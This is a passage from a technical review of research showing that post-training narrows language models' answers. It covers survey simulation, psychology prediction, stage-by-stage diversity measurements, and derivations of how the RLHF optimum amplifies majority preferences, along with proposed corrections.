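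| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base model was better at emulation than its tuned version for all three pairs, in all seven conditions and on both distances. The base models did better than the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21 on total variation. The difference arose because their misplaced answers often fell on neighbouring options. The tuned models did worse than the uniform guess in 13 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance and in all 21 on total variation.

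The base models' 11 wins over a uniform guess on total variation included all six comparisons for Democrats and very liberal people, but they lost all six for Republicans and very conservative people. This is partly because Democrats and very liberal people were less evenly divided on these questions, which makes a uniform guess less accurate for them. The base models were also somewhat less accurate about Republicans. The evidence that base models outperform their tuned versions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are accurate about any particular group.

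Differences between groups provide the best evidence that the base models' variety was more than noise. Grief-Albert and colleagues calculated the distance between the two groups in each of the 15 pairs, both in the human data and in each model's replies. For the base models, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61 to 0.75, so groups that disagreed more in reality generally disagreed more in the simulation too. For the tuned models it was 0.35, 0.54 and 0.59, and the lowest, for Olmo 3 7B, was too weak to distinguish from chance. At 32 billion parameters, the base and tuned versions were almost level, at 0.61 and 0.59.

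Base and tuned models differed more clearly in the size of the gaps they produced between groups. On average, these gaps were about 70% as large as the real ones in base models' replies and about twice as large in tuned models' replies. A tuned model can therefore show too little variety within each group while exaggerating the differences between groups. If simulated Democrats nearly always give one answer and simulated Republicans nearly always give another, the two groups rarely agree, even though many real Democrats and Republicans do.

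Durmus and colleagues found an extreme example in 2023, when they asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults was morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default, and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would answer. About 31% of Russians and a similar share of Americans had chosen that answer in the survey.

Some of the exaggeration that Grief-Albert and colleagues found may come from their instructions to the tuned models, which asked for the response that a person with a given attribute "would give". This could be read as a request for the typical answer. In the base models' prompts, a participant only mentioned the attribute in conversation. The two kinds of model need different prompts, so no comparison can use exactly the same wording for both. The judge could also match only about 79 to 87% of the base models' replies to an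 answer option, and the errors in the table exclude the other replies.

The researchers also ran a first-token version of the test on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the base models again did better than the tuned ones at every size. The 14-billion base model did only about as well as a uniform guess on this version, possibly because it favoured options in certain positions. Its free-text replies had clearly distinguished between groups, so the first-token results alone would have badly understated what it had learned.

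### Why studies of simulated opinion disagree

When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for percentages, the tuned models usually did better than their base versions. The gain was largest for the 32B pair, where the Wasserstein error was 0.347 for the tuned model and 0.460 for the base model. The 7B models were almost level on average, but the tuned one was much better at estimating the answers of the public as a whole and worse at estimating those of very conservative people. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest errors of all, but no base version is available for comparison.

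The tuned Qwen3 model's total variation error was 0.458 when it answered as respondents and 0.213 when it stated percentages, so its narrow answers don't mean it had lost information about how Americans disagree. The base models had much of this information too, since their estimates were usually about as good as a uniform guess or better. Tuning seems mostly to have made the information easier to get by asking for it.

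According to Grief-Albert and colleagues, this difference explains much of the disagreement in earlier research. Some researchers reported that language models reproduced survey results well, while others found that the models gave nearly the same answers whatever person they were told to be. Several of the favourable studies used base models, while the unfavourable ones mostly or entirely used tuned models. Researchers also didn't distinguish between a model's ability to state survey percentages and its ability to answer as individual respondents. A tuned model can do well on the first and badly on the second, so both sets of results can be correct.

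For the two larger pairs, the tuned model's percentages were closer to people's answers, by both distances, than the base model's simulated respondents were. A researcher who wants only to forecast a poll would therefore do better to ask the tuned model for percentages. But realistic interview replies and arguments between simulated citizens require variety in the generated text itself, which the base models were better at producing.

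It is less clear why tuning has this effect. One proposal is that post-training gives the model a single character, the helpful assistant, so a tuned model asked to play a Republican produces the assistant's impression of a Republican. This would explain why tuned models caricature groups but estimate public opinion well, since a helpful assistant would try to answer a factual question correctly. A simpler possibility is that post-training lowers the entropy of everything the model writes. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. Their results come from a single survey on economic inequality, which Pew ran in 2019. The models' training text extends to 2024 or 2025, so some of the models' error could reflect real changes in opinion.

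### Predicting what people do

If tuning only lowered entropy, a tuned model would favour the same answers as its base model, but more strongly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on much more data in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. The participants judged whether strings of letters were words, chose between gambles, played economic games and decided moral dilemmas, among many other tasks.

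Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and every response. The researchers scored the model on each response, using the same penalty as next-word prediction. They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, along with versions tuned to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images.

Base models predicted people better than their tuned versions did in almost every direct comparison. The average gap in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual values, was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. These gaps are small, as social scientists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small. The researchers left out the special formatting that chat models normally receive because the tuned models predicted people even less well with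 it.

The gap has grown in newer models. The average d for instruction-tuned Qwen models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same period, the base models became better at predicting people.

Sharper predictions alone could produce such a gap, since this penalty rises when a model gives the majority answer a higher probability than the share of people who choose it. Suppose 70% of people choose option A, and one model gives A a probability of 0.70 while another gives it 0.95. The second model has the higher penalty, but both have the same accuracy if accuracy is how often a model's most probable answer matches a person's choice. That answer is A for both models, so both are right 70% of the time.

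Binz and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on the experiments in which people chose from a fixed set of options. The tuned models were less accurate too. In at least some cases, then, tuning had shifted the model's most probable response away from the one people gave, so greater determinism can't explain the whole gap in penalties. It may still explain much of it, since the accuracy results don't show how much of the gap comes from sharper predictions and how much from changes in the most probable response.

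Tuning reduced the match with people's responses in every area of psychology the researchers tested, most of all in reasoning and in experiments on language. People make predictable mistakes in reasoning tasks, and developers train models to avoid them. This makes a tuned model more useful as an assistant but less accurate as a simulation of people. Questions about abortion or taxes have no agreed correct answer, so this part of the effect may not carry over to opinion surveys. The broader finding, that tuning can change the favoured answer as well as the certainty, fits the skew that Santurkar and colleagues found.

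The study also gives a reason to doubt that better descriptions of respondents would solve the problem. Adding facts such as a participant's age, gender, nationality and education to the start of the transcript made almost no difference to either base or tuned models, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. It didn't help even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour. This is consistent with the base models' success with Democrats and Republicans in the Pew questions, because knowing how groups differ on average may be of very little help in predicting what one member will do next.

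Further training can also make models more like people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model that researchers had trained on an earlier, smaller collection of psychology experiments. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people better, with an average d of 0.28. The loss therefore seems to come from the usual aims of post-training, not from further training itself.

### Differences between simulated people

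A model can produce the right mix of answers without simulating a varied population. In one group, half the people might always answer yes and the other half always answer no. In another, everyone might answer by tossing a coin. Both groups would give 50% yes answers. Only asking each person twice would tell the groups apart, because people in the first would repeat their answers and people in the second would change theirs half the time.

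In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether simulated people differ from one another. They had models simulate 150 people and asked each simulated person twice for the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". They compared the average difference between one person's two colours with the average difference between different people's colours. If the two averages are equal, the population is in effect many copies of one person who answers somewhat randomly. The larger the gap, the more the individuals differ. Human participants scored 15.82 on the paper's scale, and no model came close.

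The second task asked which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers used clustering to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each item. Among people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Only a few models reached the human level, and none of those were preference-trained. Unlike people, the models generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals. The researchers suggest that developers may have paid special attention to political subjects during tuning, but they did not test this.

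In both tasks, models trained on preferences were less diverse on average than the models they were paired with. The estimated effects, −0.495 on the colour scale and −0.079 on the probability scale, were both statistically significant. The two Gemma models were exceptions under some settings.

The study by Murthy and colleagues is weaker evidence about base models than it may appear. Only one of its five pairs included a base model, comparing the base version of Llama 2 with its chat version, and that base model gave so many invalid answers that it was left out of the results for both tasks. The other four pairs each compared a fine-tuned model with another that had also been through preference training, so the remaining evidence is about the preference stage. In all four, the preferences came from AI models rather than people. All the models had 7 billion parameters, and some pairs also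 differed in their earlier fine-tuning.

The researchers tried to make the simulated people more varied by raising the temperature, by giving each person a race, gender, home town, age and job, or by starting the prompt with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, sometimes with its words scrambled. The Wikipedia sentences, scrambled or not, increased diversity more than the personal descriptions or the higher temperature did, but the simulated people were still less varied than real people.

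In the similarity task, two simulated people agreed about as often as two real people did, or less often. But the clustering method found little sign of distinct groups with different concepts among the simulated people, so most of their disagreement was unstructured. Real people's disagreements about politicians did fall into such groups. A researcher who measured only agreement would have missed this difference and might have concluded that the simulation was varied enough.

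## Which stage of training narrows the answers

Most of the comparisons in the previous section can't show which stage of post-training reduces variety, because they are between a base model and a finished assistant that had usually been through several stages. People often blame RLHF because it is the best-known stage. To find the stage responsible, researchers have to measure the same model after each one.

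### The early case against preference training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following, starting from two base models. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike their training data, but their summaries were significantly less diverse. As Skobelev, Fithian and Han note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the study found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following, which is closer to an assistant's work.

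O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also measured diversity after each stage. They distinguished between how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token and how varied its finished outputs are. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so the choice of measure can change which stage seems to reduce diversity more.

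Another early study, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024), sampled 4,374 stories from three successive OpenAI models and found that later versions of GPT-3 were less able to write from different perspectives. Hamilton attributes this to overfitting during alignment training, but the study compared finished versions, so it can't show which part of that training caused the decline.

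Santurkar and colleagues' survey doesn't single out reinforcement learning either. The RLHF model text-davinci-003 matched the American public less well than the base models did, but so did its predecessor, text-davinci-002. A forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, describes text-davinci-002 as a supervised model. The post compared both with a base model on a handful of prompts, too few to settle much, and concluded that the collapse of fine-tuned models was not a robust finding. Although supervised, text-davinci-002 seems to have learned by imitating samples that people had rated highly, so human preferences could have narrowed its answers without any reinforcement learning.

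### A model tested after each stage

Ziaei provides the most direct evidence on opinion questions. She tested the base model Llama 3.1 70B and its three Tülu 3 versions, taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

Her World Values Survey test had 10,000 respondent-question pairs. The model read a description of about 60 words giving the respondent's age, sex, country, religion and broad values. The last row of the table shows the DPO version after she trained it further on other survey questions. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

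| Version | Spread ratio | Western countries | Other countries | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 | 50.3% |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 50.6% |
| DPO version trained on survey answers | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 57.9% |

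The spread ratio fell by 0.63 during SFT, and its later changes were small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. Nearly all the narrowing in this model therefore happened before any training on comparisons.

Some of that narrowing was an improvement, since the base model's answers varied more than people's. About a third of the drop in the ratio brought it to the human level of 1, and the rest took it below. But SFT did more than remove noise. The Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's rose from 0.52 to 0.71, although the margins of error overlap. Exact matches increased by less than one percentage point.

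The test has other weaknesses. The base model received plain text to complete and the later versions received a chat, so the prompt format changed along with the training. The test also used only six questions, and the ratio varied so widely among them that a different six could have given quite different averages. After the survey training, the ratio was 0.97 for confidence in religious institutions and 0 for whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. On that question, the model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, whereas Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

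The biggest difficulty is that Ziaei used greedy decoding, which takes only each model's most probable answer. Even a perfect model would therefore have a ratio below 1, because it would give the same answer for everyone who fits the same description. Ziaei estimated that always giving the average answer of people with the same description would produce a ratio of about 0.31, so 0.60 isn't low by that standard. To tell whether a tuned model is too narrow, researchers also need to examine answers drawn at random from the model.

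### Changing the temperature

Temperature controls how a program draws answers from a model's probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, higher values flatten them, and values near 0 amount to greedy decoding.

Raising the sampling temperature is one way to test what tuning has done. If tuning only sharpened a 70–30 split into 97–3, a temperature of about 4.1 would restore the original split. Temperature never changes the order of the answers, so it can't undo tuning that has put a different answer on top. It also can't undo tuning that has made the model answer alike for everyone.

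Ziaei trained two models on survey answers with DPO, the Tülu model in the table and the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, and tested them at temperatures from 0 to 1. Their spread ratios barely rose with temperature. At a temperature of 1, only 3.7% of the Tülu model's answers and 7.1% of the Qwen model's differed from their greedy answers.

These figures are very low. The Tülu model matched respondents' real answers 58% of the time. If it had been well calibrated, its top answer would have had an average probability of 58%, and random draws would have changed about 42% of its answers. The model was far too certain, and greedy decoding did not cause its overconfidence.

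Ziaei's test didn't go above a temperature of 1, and a higher one might have recovered some of the spread. Grief-Albert and colleagues did sample their tuned models at 1.5, though, and those models still matched people less well than their base versions. Ziaei also didn't repeat the test on the base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions, so it is unclear how large the drop at SFT would be with random draws.

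Raising the spread ratio is easy if accuracy doesn't matter. When Ziaei replaced about 5% of the Tülu model's answers with those of a much less accurate Qwen model that had not been tuned on surveys, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 on held-out data. A few outlying answers add a lot to the standard deviation when nearly all the others are the same. The Wasserstein distance improved only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

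### Differences between countries and models

The base model's spread ratio was about the same for Western and other countries. A large gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning and persisted through the later stages. Ziaei's survey training widened it. After that training, the ratio was 0.87 for Great Britain and 0.73 for the United States, but 0.25 for Kenya, 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria.

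Greedy decoding can't fully explain the lowest figures. For Nigeria, always giving the average answer of people with the same description would have produced a ratio of 0.31, nearly three times the model's. The model missed differences between Nigerians that were predictable from their descriptions. Average error wouldn't have revealed this, because most of the tuned models had similar errors for the two groups of countries.

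Ziaei suggests that the training text may contain less about the non-Western countries, but she didn't measure this. The gap was between 0.20 and 0.43 for every tuned model outside the Qwen family, but at most 0.08 for the Qwen models before survey training.

She also tested several commercial models, none of which is now its maker's latest. GPT-4o had a spread ratio of 0.58, Claude Opus 4 had 0.60 and GPT-5.4-mini had 0.65. We can't tell how much post-training changed these models without testing their base versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.87, but its answers were further from people's than those of the other three, and about 16% of its replies were unusable. Two models tuned from the same base, Llama 3.1 70B, give a more useful comparison. Meta's own version had a ratio of 0.71 and the finished Tülu model had 0.60, so the difference must come from the post-training recipes or from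 chance.

### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers a wider range of tasks. The researchers compared three lines of models that all began with the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3:

- Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
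- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT data came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in a numerical representation of their meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The researchers used PRISM, a collection of prompts, to test for a range of views on contested topics.

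| Line and tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93 |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95 |

Averaged over all tasks, nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while Instruct also lost a substantial amount during direct preference optimization (DPO). On PRISM, most of the loss in both model lines came during SFT, which agrees with Ziaei's result for the Tülu models.

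Reinforcement learning is evidently compatible with variety, but the RL-Zero result is weak evidence about RLHF. Most of these models were rewarded for mathematics, programming or following precise instructions, so little in their training encouraged a change in how they discuss contested topics. They also improved little as assistants. A judge model preferred their PRISM answers to the base model's in only 52 to 63% of comparisons, compared with 94% for the finished Think model and 91% for the Instruct model.

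The 78% loss on PRISM doesn't establish a 78% loss of opinions, because the PRISM figures measure how similar whole texts are, and two essays can be very similar while reaching opposite conclusions. The researchers checked separately for contradictions, using a scale on which 0 means the answers imply one another, 1 means they are neutral, and higher scores mean they tend to conflict. The base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95, a much smaller loss than on PRISM. The researchers could not tell whether Think's remaining contradictions came from different points of view or from incoherence.

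Two checks made it less likely that the way they generated the answers had caused the collapse. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. This reduced the base model's diversity by 11%, compared with the 62% that Think lost at SFT. However, they didn't report how a higher temperature would affect the tuned models. They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. This lowered accuracy on hard problems but restored almost no diversity on PRISM, where the score rose from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model.

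### Removing wrong answers

Some diversity isn't worth keeping. A base model can get a mathematics problem wrong in many ways, and training that corrects these errors also makes the answers more alike. The researchers therefore measured diversity again on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct answers.

On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. In mathematics, between 57% and 64% remained. On two programming tests, the figures were 38% and less than 10%, so most of the apparent loss there came from eliminating errors.

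Questions of opinion have no answer key, so nobody can make the same calculation for PRISM. The judge's strong preference for the tuned models suggests that the base model's varied replies may have included many that were rambling or irrelevant. The closest equivalent in survey research is the comparison with a uniform guess, which tests whether a base model's spread of answers carries any information about people's opinions.

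### Separating the data from the method

Each stage introduces new data as well as a new method, and neither study of successive stages can fully separate the effects of the two. We therefore can't conclude from these studies that SFT causes most of the narrowing and DPO causes little.

The order of the stages also affects how much diversity each one removes. Think had so little diversity left after SFT that DPO could hardly remove more, while Instruct had more left and lost more. A small drop at DPO might therefore mean that DPO has a weak effect, or only that SFT had already removed most of the diversity. The pattern also varies between tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37%.

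The Olmo Instruct line began its SFT from the Think model, which had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. Its 38% loss in diversity therefore reflects both rounds. The second round restored some diversity, raising the PRISM score from 0.100 to 0.141. The researchers think the broader mix of sources is the likely reason, but retraining a collapsed model might have had some effect regardless of the data.

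A cleaner comparison would apply different methods to the same data. Ziaei came close by training Qwen 3.5 9B with SFT and DPO on survey answers from the same pool of respondents. SFT lowered the model's spread ratio from 0.73 to 0.68 and DPO lowered it to 0.62, though the margins of error for the two changes overlap. For DPO, the preferred answer was the respondent's own and the rejected one was a different answer from someone else.

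She also tried reinforcement learning with two rewards. Rewarding the model for matching each respondent left the ratio almost unchanged, at 0.70. The other reward, which was meant to reflect the whole distribution, was higher for answers that were more common in the respondent's country, and it reduced the ratio to 0.21. The model could maximize this reward by always giving the most common answer, so training removed most of the variety. The amount of training differed between methods, but a fall this large suggests that the choice of objective matters even when the data comes from the same people.

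### Supervised fine-tuning in both directions

Skobelev and colleagues show that SFT does not always narrow a model's answers, which suggests that the method alone is not to blame when it does. They measure diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independently drawn answers are the same. It equals the sum of the squared answer shares. The collision probability is 0.30 for people who split 30, 40, 20 and 10% over four answers, and 0.92 for a model that splits 2, 96, 1 and 1%. Dividing the model's figure by the people's gives a collision ratio of about 3.1. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too narrow compared with people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied.

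A model trained on a limited sample will miss the true shares by an amount that depends on the sample. Let p be the true shares, and let b be the average error in the model's probabilities over many training runs. The expected difference between the model's collision probability and the true one is then

variance between runs + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b,

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared errors and p·b adds up each error multiplied by the true share of that answer. The variance and the squared errors can only make the model look narrower. The last term is negative when the model underrates popular answers, and it can outweigh the other two.

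For example, suppose the true split is 70–30 and every training run produces 50–50. The variance is zero, the squared errors add up to 0.08, and the last term is −0.16, so the model's collision probability is 0.08 too low. If every run produced 90–10 instead, the squared errors would be the same but the last term would be +0.16, making the collision probability 0.24 too high. Errors of the same size can make a model too varied or too narrow, depending on their direction.

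Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference in collision probability between the target population and the model can't exceed √KL(p‖q), where p is the population's distribution and q is the model's. SFT lowers this divergence when its examples come from the target population. If training brings the divergence close enough to zero, the model's diversity must nearly match the population's.

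They tested this on four small models, using answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, and they compared the model's probabilities with that group's answers. Three of the models started with typical collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it much worse, raising the ratio to up to 2.22 on the General Social Survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

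In a similar experiment with computer programs, two models began with more varied output than programs written by people, and two with less. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level. Together, the two experiments show that SFT can widen a model's answers when the examples are varied enough. They don't show what happens when SFT first turns a base model into an assistant, because all the models had already been tuned to follow instructions.

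These results seem to conflict with Ziaei's, since SFT on survey answers made her Qwen model slightly narrower. But she counted only the most probable answer, whereas Skobelev and colleagues used all the probabilities. A model that had learned the true shares perfectly could look narrow by her method and exactly right by theirs. She also held out questions for testing, while they held out respondents.

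The narrowing at SFT in the Tülu and Olmo models may therefore have more to do with the examples than with the method. Other language models wrote most of these examples, and OpenAI had already tuned some of those models, including GPT-4, on human feedback. A model trained to imitate their answers could pick up narrowness that preference optimisation had produced in them. Neither Ziaei nor the Olmo researchers tested this, which would require training the same base model once on human-written answers and once on model-written answers to the same prompts.

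## How reward optimisation enlarges a majority

RLHF at its usual settings would turn a modest majority into near-unanimity even if the raters were a fair sample of the public and the reward model had learned their preferences exactly. Under these assumptions, a few lines of algebra give the distribution that training aims at. This derivation separates the effect of the method from that of the data, which the stage-by-stage measurements could not do.

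### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective (reward minus KL penalty) is a sum over the possible answers y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Both sums are averages over the new model's answers, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so let Z be their total and divide each by it:

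π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on the new model, and the divergence is zero only when π and π* are identical. The best possible model is therefore π*, the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and the results rescaled. For two answers A and B, Z cancels out of the odds:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β).

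Now let a share p of the population prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry reward that fits this population has exp(r(A) − r(B)) = p/(1 − p), so

odds of A = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive an equivalent formula and give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β. Training at those settings raises the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 55% of people prefer A, the odds are 1.22, which becomes 7.4 when raised to the 10th power and 55 when raised to the 20th. The table shows the probability of A when the reference model gives both answers the same probability.

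| Share preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The favoured answer doesn't need majority support. When there are more than two answers and a single set of rewards can represent the preferences, each answer's probability is proportional to its share of first choices, raised to the power 1/β, times its reference probability. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, with four answers that get 55, 20, 15 and 10%. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives each answer the same probability, the second answer falls from 20% to 0.004%. With the same β and reference model, if three answers had 40, 35 and 25%, the leading one would rise to 79%.

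*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a seemingly opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. The proof is correct, but a model could satisfy the theorem while giving the minority's answer a probability of 0.0001%. Someone who asked that model the question a thousand times would almost certainly never see that answer.

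### When the reference model already leans

At β = 1 the exponent has no effect, so a model that starts from equal odds reproduces the population's split, but few models start from equal odds. If the reference model gives A 90% and B 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. A population that prefers A by 55 to 45 raises them to 11 to 1, and A ends up with 92%. If the reference model instead gives A 10% and B 90%, A ends up with only 12%, although most people prefer it.

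Training enlarges the majority even when the reference model already matches the population. The model's odds start at p/(1 − p). Even at β = 1, training multiplies them by p/(1 − p) again, which in effect counts the population's preference twice and turns an 80–20 split into 94–6.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model is exact. They call its extreme form preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards the minority's preference. Either a very lopsided reference model or a small β can cause this collapse. Stopping the training early reduces the bias, but the training target is still biased.

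To measure how lopsided real reference models are, researchers generated pairs of replies to the same prompts and compared the two replies' probabilities under Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B. One reply usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks roughly exponentially as the reply gets longer.

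This is weaker evidence about opinions than it may seem, because the probability of an opinion is the total probability of all the replies that express it, and Xiao and colleagues did not measure that total. Two replies that take the same side can differ a millionfold in probability just because one is longer.

They also show that the bias remains if developers replace the KL divergence with another from the same broad family, the f-divergences. The optimum still multiplies the reference probability by an increasing function of the reward, but that function is no longer the exponential.

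### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty whose optimum is the population's own distribution. Let the objective be the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R is an unknown function of an answer's probability. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer. Matching the population requires π(y) to be proportional to exp(r(y)), which makes r(y) equal to log π(y) plus a constant. R must therefore satisfy

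R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.

The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π(y) is the entropy in natural logarithms, so the corrected objective is the expected reward plus the entropy. This objective has no reference model, and when there are two answers, its optimum gives A a share of exactly p.

In practice this version produced broken text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is token by token, and lower values generally indicate better text. For OPT-1.3B, it was 2,344 with the new penalty and about 7 with standard RLHF. The gap was smaller for the Llama model, at 7.15 against 5.48, but one of its replies just repeated the word "thank". Rewarding entropy encourages a model to spread its probability over all possible strings of tokens, nearly all of which are meaningless. Reward models don't learn to score such strings reliably,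 and without a reference model nothing else rules them out.

The researchers therefore used the new penalty only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and kept the ordinary KL penalty, −log(π/π_ref), below it. They trained both models on a public dataset of human comparisons. To measure success, they took two replies to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the language model's relative probabilities for the two replies and the reward model's preference between them. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B at β = 1.

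| Penalty | Divergence from reward model | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KL | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 | 0.96 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 | 0.56 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the divergence fell by about 30%, but perplexity rose and replies more than doubled in length. Entropy also fell, even though the method is meant to preserve variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may push the model toward replies the reference model already finds probable. On OPT-1.3B, the divergence fell at best from 1.16 to 0.68, again with longer replies and lower entropy.

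The theorem guarantees the right proportions among whole replies whose probability is above the threshold. The thresholds in the experiment presumably apply to single tokens, because hardly any hundred-token reply has a probability near 0.1, and the guarantee doesn't directly carry over to single tokens. The tests also didn't check whether the trained models took more varied positions on contested questions.

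### Separate weights for variety and plausibility

Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It splits into

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) − H(π, π_ref),

where H(π) is the new model's entropy and H(π, π_ref) is its cross-entropy with the reference model. The entropy term rewards variety. The cross-entropy term penalises text that the reference model finds improbable, which keeps the output fluent. A single β weights both, so a developer who lowers it to give the reward more influence also lowers the incentive for variety.

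Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight:

E[r(x, y)] + αH(π) − βH(π, π_ref).

By the same steps as before, its optimum is

odds of A = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF, and setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives plain preference matching. An intermediate setting, α = 1 and β = 0.1, removes the sharpening and most of the reference model's lean. If the reference model favours A 90–10 and the population favours it 55–45, the tuned model gives A a probability of 60%, compared with 98.5% under standard RLHF at β = 0.1.

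Developers can also train with this objective directly on pairs of answers, as in DPO. With y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ( α log[π(y_c|x)/π(y_r|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] ).

The result resembles DPO at a higher temperature, α/β, applied to whole replies. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution for each token separately, so each token adds a risk of a bad choice that derails the rest of the reply. Flattening the distribution over whole replies preserves their ranking, so the best reply remains the most likely.

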